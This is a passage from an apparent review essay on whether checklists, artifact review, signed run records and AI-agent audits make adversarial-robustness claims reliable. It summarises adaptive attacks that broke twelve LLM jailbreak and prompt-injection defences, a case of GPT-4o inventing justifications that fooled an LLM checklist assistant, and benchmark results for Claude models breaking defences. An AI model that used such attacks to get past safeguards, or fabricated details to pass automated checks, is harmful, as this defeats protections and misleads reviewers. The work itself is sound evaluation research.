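The 58% is probably too low for robust training, where Tramèr and colleagues found adaptive attacks in nearly all new defence papers by 2020. Such counts don't measure how good the attacks were. Abad and colleagues also note that an adaptive attack alone does not prove that a defence works.

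Papers at security conferences covered adaptive attacks somewhat more often than papers at AI conferences, at about 67% and 55% respectively. But only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, compared with 133 from AI conferences. The standard error of the 12-point difference is about 8 points, so chance could easily explain it. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that security reviewers, who are more used to thinking about attackers, improve how papers handle adaptive attacks.

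The review did not record how many papers repeated their experiments, but it did examine why repetition matters by running a set of defences ten times each on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of them. An author who ran one of these defences only once could have reported a much better or worse result by luck. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend repeating runs and reporting a measure of spread.

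*Auto-ART* is closer to the subject of robust training but provides little evidence about what papers omit. It rates the reproducibility of robustness research on a three-point scale, and its list includes many attacks and benchmarks as well as defences. The lowest grade is "partial" reproducibility, so there is no grade for a paper that nobody could reproduce.

### What a "Yes" or a "No" can hide

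Authors' justifications on the NeurIPS form are more informative than their answers. The examples below show different ways to answer the question on error bars. They come from papers on related topics and aren't evidence of how common each kind of answer is.

*SLDR* (2026) proposes a way to protect language models from people who retrain them on harmful data. It answers "Yes" to the question on error bars, and justifies this by saying that its experiments cover different datasets, model architectures and proportions of harmful data, which "should all be able to demonstrate statistical significance". Varying these conditions shows whether a method works in more than one setting, but it can't demonstrate statistical significance, because each result could still come from a lucky run. Under the form's rules, this justification does not support a "Yes".

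*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), an attack paper, answers "No" and explains that it measures attack success over 1,000 generated outputs and that repeating all the training runs would have taken too much compute. Readers therefore know that the results don't include variation between runs. The paper could still have given error bars for the 1,000 outputs without more experiments. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. This "No" is more useful than the "Yes" in *SLDR*, although an audit that only counted "Yes" answers would rank *SLDR* higher.

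*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also answers "No" on error bars. By contrast, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* trains its basic detector with four seeds, trains three more models for each of nine strengths of adversarial training, and gives confidence intervals for every setting. That makes 31 training runs, which is feasible for a small detector but would not be feasible for many groups working with large image classifiers.

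### A robustness checklist, filled in

Authors rarely have to answer the 2019 robustness checklist, but some do so voluntarily. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) devote an appendix of *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* to it, and write that their evaluation is trustworthy because they have verified all the items. Many of their answers are sound, so the appendix is a fairer test of self-reporting than an obviously careless one would be.

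Their method changes how adversarial training finds its adversarial examples. Instead of running PGD on every image, it trains a second network, the attacker, to produce the changes. The one-step version gives the attacker an image and the gradient of the loss. The two-step version uses the attacker twice in a row. Only the classifier remains after training, and it is an ordinary network. These are its results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, where CW is a well-known attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017:

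| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW | Its own learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported | not reported | does not apply |
| One-step version | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 49.68% |
| Two-step version | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 52.71% |

The next table compares some of the appendix's answers with the rest of the paper.

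| Checklist item | Answer in the appendix | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Precise threat model | The model has no detector or denoiser and does not rely on masked gradients | The main text gives the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge |
| Adaptive attacks | CW, PGD and the learned attacker | CW and PGD are standard attacks, and the classifier trained against the learned one |
| Adaptive attacks beat all others | Refers to the black-box results | 100-step PGD beats the learned attacker |
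| Black-box attacks do worse than white-box ones | Yes | The black-box tests used versions trained with a smaller attacker network |
| Random search does worse than PGD | Yes | 100,000 random changes per image lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points |
| Attacks have converged | Refers to a graph | The graph covers only CIFAR-100 |
| Code and trained models | No entry | A footnote promises code after acceptance |

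The answer on adaptive attacks is the most doubtful. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if someone builds it after the defence is complete. CW predates this defence, so using it with its usual settings does not qualify, but one answer in the appendix labels it an "adaptive attack".

The learned attacker more plausibly counts as adaptive, since Jiang and colleagues designed it for this particular model. But the classifier was trained against that attacker throughout, so we would expect it to do well in the test. It did, and standard PGD with 100 steps found more adversarial examples than the learned attacker. If the learned attacker counts as adaptive, the paper's figures show that it fails the requirement to beat every other attack.

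The mislabelling does limited harm here because standard attacks need little adaptation for an ordinary classifier like this one. It would have been better to explain this in response to the item than to relabel the attacks.

The answer on the threat model has the opposite problem. It omits the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, although all three are in the main text. An auditor would mark the threat model as missing after reading only the appendix, but as present after reading the whole paper. The appendix is also presented as covering every item, but it omits the release of code and trained models, an item the guidelines list under severe flaws.

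Even a careful auditor would have trouble determining the number of training runs. Jiang and colleagues write that they repeated five runs with different seeds and reported the worst result. They may have trained five models or attacked one model five times. Either way, readers can't tell from the worst result how much trained models vary.

Jiang and colleagues ran the fewest checks on their highest scores, which came from combining their method with adversarial interpolation, another robust training method. In their tests, the original interpolation method kept 75.33% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, 67.84% under PGD with 100 steps, and 61.69% under CW with 100 steps. These drops suggest that the shorter attack had not converged. The combined method kept 80.87%, 79.20% and 73.46% under the same attacks. For both methods, the results table includes only PGD and CW, with no random search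 or learned attacker.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that their version of adversarial interpolation was significantly more robust, with 73.46% accuracy under attack. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of another model trained with adversarial interpolation to 36.5%. If stronger attacks work equally well on the new version, the 73.46% figure is far too high. The paper's long appendix could easily give readers more confidence in this figure than the tests justify.

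### Which omissions could reverse a conclusion?

A missing item is most serious when the authors did not do the work at all. The reported robust accuracy may still be right if they ran a strong attack and forgot to describe it, but it may be wrong by tens of percentage points if they never ran one. A reader usually can't tell which happened from the paper alone.

The choice of attack can matter more than everything else on the lists. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training and tests it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. At ε = 8/255, the paper reports robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Without the AutoAttack result, the method would have seemed about as good as the plain adversarial training of Gowal and colleagues, which kept 50.80% with the same architecture under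 much stronger attacks than PGD alone. The two groups used different training settings, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42.43% and 50.80%.

Leaving out repeat runs with different seeds can reverse only smaller differences between methods. The same paper reports three training runs per method, with a spread of about half a point. Its method beat N-FGSM, a rival, by 0.78 points under AutoAttack. If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead would need to be about 1.2 points to be significant. A paper that reported one run of each could have ranked the two methods in either order. The choice of seed matters much more only for methods whose training sometimes collapses.

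A robust accuracy is almost meaningless without the perturbation budget. The new method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 76.14% at 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 42.43% at 8/255. Someone comparing two papers without knowing their budgets could mistake an easier test for a better method. The number of attack steps matters for the same reason, and Carlini and colleagues say it is especially important to report. They also advise against including a massive table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence, since the space could be used to explain how the important attacks were applied.

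An incomplete test of the baseline can put the wrong method ahead even if the new method's own figure is correct. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues took the accuracy of plain adversarial training from earlier work and reported it only under 20-step PGD, where their one-step version led by 4.1 points. Under 100-step PGD, the one-step version's accuracy was 47.72%, only 0.7 points above the baseline's 20-step result, and they gave no 100-step result for the baseline. The one-step version probably still leads, because Croce and Hein's strongest cross-entropy attack lowered a plain model with the same reported accuracy to 44.8%. The CIFAR-100 results are much better evidence for the method. Jiang and colleagues trained that baseline themselves and ran the same attacks on all three models. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 22.06% for the plain model, 26.69% for the one-step version and 29.75%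 for the two-step version.

Testing on too narrow a range of data may also produce a misleading conclusion. Abad and colleagues retested 15 backdoor defences and found that several did well on handwritten digits but failed on ImageNet-1K. Only one defence blocked the attacks on ImageNet-1K while keeping the model accurate. However, they used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results.

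Clean accuracy can affect whether a model is worth using, even though leaving it out of a paper does not change the robust accuracy. Both versions by Jiang and colleagues lost between 1 and 2 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images compared with plain adversarial training, which is a small loss for a real gain in robustness.

Missing code, weights and software versions mostly make a result harder to check, though help from the authors can sometimes make up for this. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the help.

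Withholding code can also protect a false claim from scrutiny. Abad and colleagues considered for retesting only defences with public code that ran. This excluded the roughly one in five papers without code, however weak their original tests were.

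## Have checklists made robustness claims more reliable?

Better reporting does not by itself make a result true, because authors can describe a weak attack in full detail. Checklists could help in three ways, and each needs its own evidence:

- reporting: papers leave out fewer of the facts that readers need
- practice: authors run attacks and checks that they would otherwise have skipped
- survival: published robust accuracies hold up when other people attack the same models harder.

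Whether a defence's claimed robustness holds up against later attacks matters most to anyone who wants to use the defence or build on it. This is also the hardest outcome to measure, and most research on checklists studies reporting instead.

### How to measure whether claims survive

The natural measure is overestimation by year of publication. For the set of papers P_t from period t, let rᵢ be the robust accuracy that paper i reported and aᵢ the lowest accuracy that anyone has since found under the same threat model. The average overestimation is

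$$\bar O_t = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{i \in P_t}\left(r_i - a_i\right)$$

If a guideline works, this average should be lower for papers written after it appeared.

Other changes can also lower average overestimation. People have had less time to attack the defenses in newer papers, so aᵢ may still be too high for them. The methods have also changed. If more authors use plain adversarial training and fewer add random or gradient-blocking components, average overestimation falls even if nobody evaluates more carefully, because adversarially trained networks are easier to test. Since 2020, many authors have also run AutoAttack themselves. If the re-evaluation also uses AutoAttack, rᵢ and aᵢ come from the same test and barely differ, whether or not a better attack exists.

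Researchers who break defences pick targets that look doubtful or illustrate an idea, so their results are weak evidence about the average paper. Their studies also lack a control group, since anyone could read the 2019 robustness guidelines. A convincing study would draw papers at random from each year and have one team attack them all with equal effort, but nobody appears to have published one.

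### Reporting at NeurIPS

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from below 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, the first year authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted. The checklist may explain little of this increase, because NeurIPS introduced a code policy in the same year and ICML reached 67% without a checklist.

Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. These reviewers also gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues took as a sign that the checklist helps both authors and reviewers. But reviewers may have rated the checklist as useful because they already liked the paper. Papers with "yes" answers also often had higher acceptance rates, though Pineau and colleagues warned that other factors, such as the paper's topic, might be responsible.

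The programme's organisers wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that their measures improved the quality of papers, even though they had reason to report a success. They listed the checklist's effect on the soundness of results as an open question. The 2019 reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers, could have provided some evidence, but the organisers found that most of the resulting reports could not be reduced to a single score.

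### Ten thousand checklists from language research

The largest study of a machine-learning checklist comes from natural language processing (NLP). In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared these with 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference, which Dodge and others had already checked by hand for ten of the items. Authors reported eight of the ten items more often after the conferences introduced the checklist, including hyperparameters, computing costs, validation results and summary statistics.

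This comparison is between what readers found in 2018 and what authors later said about their own papers. Authors tend to rate their own papers generously, as the NeurIPS answers about code showed. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that if NLP authors were no more accurate than NeurIPS authors, about 33% of accepted papers had code, not the 47.5% that claimed it. The 2018 sample is also small, with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. But it covered only experimental results, where these items nearly always apply, so the 2018 rates may also be too high. The checklist probably improved reporting, but it is hard to say by how much.

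After this first improvement, reporting levelled off. Excluding items affected by changes to the form, answers differed between conferences by 2.2 points on average and by at most 6.6. The data cover only about a year, a short time for detecting a trend. But reporting still had plenty of room to improve, since fewer than half of the submissions reported summary statistics such as means or error bars.

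The study also gives some idea of how honestly authors fill in such forms. Papers with more "yes" answers generally had higher acceptance rates, except for the 664 papers (about 6% of the total) that answered "yes" to everything. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below the average for their conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box to get through the form quickly. One conference let authors leave questions blank, and the 89 papers with completely blank checklists had an acceptance rate 24 points below average.

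Reviewers therefore seem to have judged papers on their content rather than their checklist answers, which is reassuring. For readers, however, a fully ticked checklist was a slightly bad sign. The NLP data suggest that authors may tick every box without reading the questions.

### Randomised trials in biology and medicine

None of this evidence comes from an experiment with a control group. Biology and medicine have better evidence, because their journals have used reporting checklists for decades and researchers have tested some of these checklists in randomised trials.

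The most relevant trial tested the ARRIVE checklist, which covers experiments on animals. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group for a completed checklist showing the page where they addressed each item, and handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Two trained assessors scored each of the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled disagreements.

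No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant ones without the checklist and 39.5% with it. The table shows the one item that clearly improved, followed by four that help readers judge whether an experiment was biased.

| Item reported in the paper | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Living conditions of the animals, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
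| Whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether the people measuring the results knew which group an animal was in | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals the researchers excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How the researchers chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.6% |

Of the 38 requirements, only living conditions showed a statistically significant improvement in reporting. Hair and colleagues did not run a separate test on random assignment, but the difference of 12 points is more than three standard errors, so the checklist may have helped there too. However, this was one of several comparisons they had not planned. Reporting was slightly better on most requirements. Because the trial was designed to detect changes of about 20 points, it rules out a large general benefit but not a small one.

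Authors can easily add details about food and lighting to a finished manuscript on an animal study. They could just as easily write that nobody was blinded, but they may be tempted to leave that out because it makes the study look weaker. A robustness checklist creates the same temptation. Adding a forgotten step size is harmless, but admitting that nobody tried an adaptive attack could get the paper rejected.

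*PLOS ONE* never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues think this may explain the poor result. They cite earlier work in which reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals that made authors complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers. The NeurIPS form also relies largely on authors' own statements, though NeurIPS reviewers can see the answers and are supposed to consider them.

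The evidence for CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials of medical treatments, is more encouraging but comes from weaker study designs. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete trial reports on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. Their reports were 81% more likely to explain how the researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would get.

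None of the 50 evaluations was randomised. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, so their reports might have been better even without it. Three of the review's authors disclose that they also lead the CONSORT group. The review concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting, and found that reports were still far from complete.

Later research has clarified little. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes an inconclusive systematic review of nine guidelines. In a randomised trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave authors writing templates with the guideline items built in, and found no reliable evidence that these helped (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*). *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes the reporting of trials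 as inadequate, 29 years after the first version of CONSORT.

A robustness checklist could improve experiments as well as reporting, provided that authors see it early enough. In biology, a checklist at submission can change only what authors write, because nobody can go back and randomise the animals once an experiment is over. Robustness researchers still have their model, so if they notice a missing attack while filling in the checklist, they can run it before the deadline.

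### More adaptive attacks, but not better ones

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They credit recent guidelines and other efforts in the field for the increase.

These figures come from three groups of papers chosen in different ways, but a rise from almost none to almost all is too large for those differences to explain. It is hard to credit the 2019 checklist alone, because the rise had begun by 2018. The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018 embarrassed many authors by publicly breaking their defences, and this may have influenced researchers more than any checklist. The 2019 checklist could still have helped the practice spread.

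The new practice did not make the claims reliable. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied in 2020, and most of these added no robustness. In 2024, the defence Sabre failed even the simpler sanity checks.

### Did overestimation shrink after 2020?

For adversarial training on images, the published figures became much more reliable after AutoAttack appeared in March 2020. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the page that accompanies the code, lists each paper's reported robust accuracy next to the figure under AutoAttack. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the overestimation that AutoAttack can detect.

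The list has both figures for 42 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031, most of them trained with some form of adversarial training. The table below groups them by preprint date or, if the list links to no preprint, by the date RobustBench gives for the paper.

| Paper first appeared | Models | Median overestimation | Mean overestimation | Overestimated by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
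| Up to March 2020 | 31 | 3.9 points | 11.0 points | 9 |
| April 2020 or later | 11 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0 |

The median is still 3.2 points without the four models that AutoAttack reduced to below 20% accuracy, so the early results do not depend on a few unusual defences. The figures are approximate because some papers had tested a subset of the images or a different model trained in the same way.

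This improvement doesn't seem to have come directly from the 2019 guidelines, which did not eliminate large errors within a year. At least eight of the nine models with overestimates above 10 points appeared after the guidelines. Three of the 31 models have preprints older than the guidelines, and their overestimates were only 2.5 to 3.4 points. This doesn't show that evaluations got worse in 2019, since people had reason to keep older models on the list only if they had held up well.

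The zeros in the second row are also less impressive than they look. For six of the eleven later models, the reported figure matches AutoAttack's to two decimal places because authors had begun to report AutoAttack results themselves. Gowal and colleagues, who contributed four of the others, used an additional attack and reported figures slightly below AutoAttack's. On CIFAR-100, however, AutoAttack lowered two of their reported figures by 0.6 and 0.8 points, so small overestimates still occurred.

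The change is still an improvement, because an author who runs AutoAttack will catch an overestimate like the one for adversarial interpolation before publication. However, a stronger test might lower the newer figures.

### What happened when people went beyond AutoAttack

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. For 82 of them, the AutoAttack figure was also the lowest known robust accuracy. For another 11, the developers' own evaluations had lowered the figure by at most 0.13 percentage points. For the remaining five, it had fallen by between 0.4 and 11.1 points.

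Judging by these numbers, AutoAttack seems fairly accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but this isn't proof, because two identical figures may mean either that stronger attacks failed or that nobody tried any. The leaderboard also leaves out randomised defences and others that AutoAttack handles badly, so it covers the models whose claims are most likely to hold up.

The exceptions matter because several of them reverse the comparison that researchers would want to make. In each of the four cases below, researchers extended an existing robust model with either a neural ODE block, which passes the network's internal features through a differential equation, or MeanSparse, which removes small variations in those features. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10, and the last is from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench.

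| Added component | Original model, lowest known accuracy | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, all four modified models seem to do better than the originals, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the strongest known attack on each model, these gains disappear, and all four do worse than the originals. The smallest differences, of 0.4 and 0.6 points, might vanish if someone attacked the original models equally hard, so these results don't establish that MeanSparse always does harm.

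The attacks responsible were already known. For MeanSparse, evaluators used the substitute-gradient technique that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018. For the neural ODE block, they made adversarial examples on the original model and tried them on the modified one, which the 2019 guidelines also recommend. AutoAttack had raised a warning about the neural ODE model but not about the models with MeanSparse. The neural ODE paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, two years after the conference first required a checklist at submission.

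Part of the improvement since 2020 may also come from a change in the defenses researchers try. In 2021, Croce and colleagues noted that the best models for norm-bounded changes to the input were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping or weight averaging. Classifiers trained this way are easy to test properly with attacks. If researchers had kept inventing unusual components as often as they did in 2018, the average overestimation of robustness might have fallen much less.

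### Twelve defences for language models

The trend in image classification did not carry over to language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They followed each paper's original test procedure, added benchmarks, and used adaptive attackers with large computing budgets. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

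Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Differences this large undermine most of the original robustness claims. The tests varied between defences, so the success rates can't be compared with each other. The defences were also not a random sample, so we can't infer what share of all language-model defences would fail.

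Nasr and colleagues consider the evaluation of language-model defences "strictly worse" than that of image defences a decade earlier. The advice to use adaptive attacks had been public for years, and several of the people who wrote it were still active in the field. But nobody had to read it, and many researchers who moved into language models probably never did.

This is strong evidence that publishing guidelines is not enough to change how a new field works, but much weaker evidence about what happens when authors follow them, because most of these authors did not. The ARRIVE trial is a rough comparison. Hair and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the authors who had completed the checklist, and the results hardly changed. The closest equivalent for robustness is the thirteen defences from 2020, which failed although nearly all their authors had tried adaptive attacks.

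### How much credit do the checklists deserve?

An optimist can point to a great deal of progress in image classification. Code is much easier to get than in 2017, authors routinely consider attackers who know the defence, and overestimates of 20 or 30 points have become rare among models on public leaderboards. The guidelines may also have helped indirectly, since AutoAttack was a response to their shortcomings and may have done more good than they did.

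A sceptic can reply that no study has shown that a checklist caused any of this. Adaptive attacks were already spreading before the 2019 list appeared. Overestimation on the leaderboard fell when a free standard test became available, not when the guidelines did. The drop was mainly for models that the test suits, and the old mistakes returned as soon as researchers moved to a problem without a standard test.

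The evidence favours scepticism, at least about general conference checklists. Their measured effects are on reporting, and these are modest and partly based on authors' own answers. The robustness guidelines deserve more credit because they taught people how to find errors, including many who later broke defences. But they seem to work best when someone else applies them to a finished model, since authors testing their own defence have a reason to stop once the results look good.

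A conference could settle much of this with a randomised trial. It could ask half of the authors of robustness papers to answer questions about their attacks before submission, then have one team attack the models from both groups. The 31 early models on Croce and Hein's list give an idea of the size needed. Their overestimation had a mean of 11.0 points and a standard deviation σ of 15.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the questions cut the mean by half, d = 5.5 points, each group would need about

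$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 15.3^2}{5.5^2} \approx 121 \text{ papers}$$

This assumes that overestimation would vary as much among new papers as it did among those 31. Attacking more than 240 models by hand would take far more work than any re-evaluation so far. A trial that used only an automatic test would take much less work, but it would miss errors that the test cannot detect.

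## Can compliance be checked instead of declared?

Checklists mostly record what authors say they did. Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that someone who invented their results can tick "Yes" on every item. They cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, and up to a third admitted other questionable practices.

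In robustness research, honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than fraud. The authors of a paper with a bug in its attack code don't know about the bug, so they will fill in the form wrongly in good faith. A useful check therefore has to find errors as well as lies. Several kinds of check are possible, and they answer different questions:

| Question | Who or what could check it | What the check can miss |
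|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its threat model and attack settings? | A language model that reads the paper | Invented details |
| Does the code produce the reported figures? | Artifact reviewers, human or AI | A weak attack that the code runs correctly |
| How many models did the authors train? | A program that records and signs each run | Runs made without the program |
| Is the true robust accuracy lower than reported? | An outsider or AI agent that attacks the model | Adversarial examples that the attack doesn't find |

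### Language models that read the paper

NeurIPS tried out an automated checklist assistant in 2024, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the 15 questions on that year's form, GPT-4 received the author's answer, the justification and the text of the paper, and returned comments and a score. Authors could use the assistant before they submitted, and reviewers never saw the results. Volunteers sent in 184 different papers, some more than once, for a total of 234 submissions.

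Of the 63 people who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Expectations had been higher. Authors who described problems most often complained of inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses), then excessive strictness (14). In one case the feedback treated a thought experiment as a real one and called for details of the set-up. The assistant also marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement for every participant, and 12 or more for over half of them, so a reviewer would learn little from these warnings.

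Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of 40 resubmissions. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "No" to "Yes". They may have added error bars or only reconsidered the answer.

The assistant was easy to fool. Goldberg and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant accepted a hardware description that GPT-4o had invented in one case and a placeholder address for a code repository in another. The assistant also couldn't open links or inspect figures and tables. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that it could help authors but might be "a poor substitute for human review".

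A tool of this kind could easily check whether a robustness paper states the norm, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. It might also flag a justification that doesn't support its answer, such as the "Yes" on error bars in *SLDR*. Today's models read much better than GPT-4, but no reader can tell from the text alone whether an attack was strong. GPT-4 could find fault with the Sabre paper because the paper itself reported the impossible results.

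### People and agents that run the code

Artifact reviewers at security conferences go further and run the code, which takes a lot of work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Olszewski and others spent more than eight person-years checking 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 298 of the papers came with artifacts. Fewer than half of these ran, and only 20% of the code the team tested gave the published results.

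It is unclear how much official artifact review helps. According to Keita and Homan, Olszewski's team found no significant improvement in the availability or functioning of artifacts after conferences set up review committees. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites another study of top security conferences that found artifact review made reproduction more successful. Both findings could be true if review helps the papers that go through it but doesn't change how many authors take part.

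Authors can pass an artifact review without supporting their claims. They can submit a script that prints saved numbers instead of computing them, or working code whose results are plausible but less favourable than those of the run reported in the paper. An honest author who tested the defence with a weak attack can also pass.

Language models can do some of the checking. In just over 72% of cases, the toolkit that Heye and colleagues built correctly judged whether a paper was reproducible. It set up only 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run, so its failure to run an artifact is poor evidence against a paper. One part of the toolkit rates how reproducible a paper seems from its text, and authors could probably raise that rating by writing more confidently.

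Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report a more ambitious trial at the STAI-X conference. It covered 133 figures and tables in 36 accepted papers. For each one, authors first stated which command produced it, how long the command would take and how much of the result the released code could reproduce. One AI agent then examined the code, and a second reviewed the first one's findings. People approved every request before it went to the authors, and the conference would not publish a paper until its authors had dealt with these requests.

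The agents failed to run the code for 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of those cases, they found no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the authors had already disclosed that some data were private. They also found problems with three results whose code did run. In total, the conference raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. It eventually closed all 20, though some results were still only partly reproduced.

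Dong and colleagues then audited the ten papers again, three times with the authors' statements and three times with a blank form. The agent flagged 58% of results for author action when it had the statements and 72% when it did not. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the statements gave the agent useful information, but it could also mean that the agent accepted the authors' explanations too readily. An author who wants to avoid questions could declare that the code reproduces only part of a result.

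The repeat audits took a median of 40 minutes and about 25 million tokens per paper. Checking robustness results would need more computation than agents could do at STAI-X, where they had at most 30 minutes for each figure or table. At the speed that Croce and colleagues measured for AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, an agent could test about 420 images in that time, which gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a large error in the reported figure but not to confirm a half-point lead.

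Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort around ICML 2026, in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 accepted papers over 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and 23% of the papers had at least one claim that someone contested or found to be false. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. An automated judge checked the reports, and the organisers offered only $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Many of the attempts were probably small. An agent's report that a paper is wrong also needs checking, since Dong and colleagues mention one case in which the organisers withdrew an accusation because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

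### Signed records of each run

Artifact review shows what the code can produce now, but not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. Keita and Homan want conferences to require proof that it did, in a form that authors can't later alter or deny. They call this property "experiment nonrepudiation" and have built a tool for it, K-Veritas.

To use K-Veritas, an author puts a short command in front of the usual training command. K-Veritas then records the run's printed output, source files, and processor, graphics card and memory use. When the run ends, it computes a digest, a string of 64 characters that would change if anyone altered the record, and sends it to a separate server. The server signs the digest with a key that the author doesn't have. The server never receives the training data.

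Let R be the record of the run that K-Veritas observed, and let R\* be a different record that a cheating author presents with a signature σ\*. Keita and Homan's guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \;\wedge\; R^* \neq R\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero. The guarantee is only that nobody has changed the record. K-Veritas reads the results from what the program prints, so a script that prints "robust accuracy 60%" will get a valid record with that number in it. Checks on hardware use can catch a script that does no real work, but not one that does heavy computation and then prints a number its author chose. Someone who controls the operating system can also feed the tool false readings.

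In robust training, signed records would be most useful for counting runs. K-Veritas registers every run it observes, including failed ones, and the final record shows how many the author kept. This would make it harder to train ten models and report only the best. Such a record would also have settled whether Jiang and colleagues trained five models or attacked one model five times. But an author can still try seeds without the tool and then record only the best run.

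The tool adds little work for authors. A conference would need to trust whoever holds the signing key, and Keita and Homan propose an independent non-profit organisation with several signing servers in the long run. They would start with voluntary records and expect that conferences could make them compulsory in three to eight years. They developed K-Veritas and so have an interest in its adoption, though they say that any tool with the same security properties would do. A record cannot show whether an experiment was well designed, as they acknowledge, so a flawed robustness evaluation would still get a valid signature.

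### Attacks by AI agents

None of these methods tests the central claim, that the model is hard to fool. Somebody has to attack the model to test that, and the question is whether an AI agent can do this well enough.

*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a paper and the code of a defence against adversarial examples. The agent has to write a program that produces altered images which fool the defended model. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 versions of published defences that Google researchers rewrote as exercises for a self-study course. These are the results from ICML 2025:

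| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
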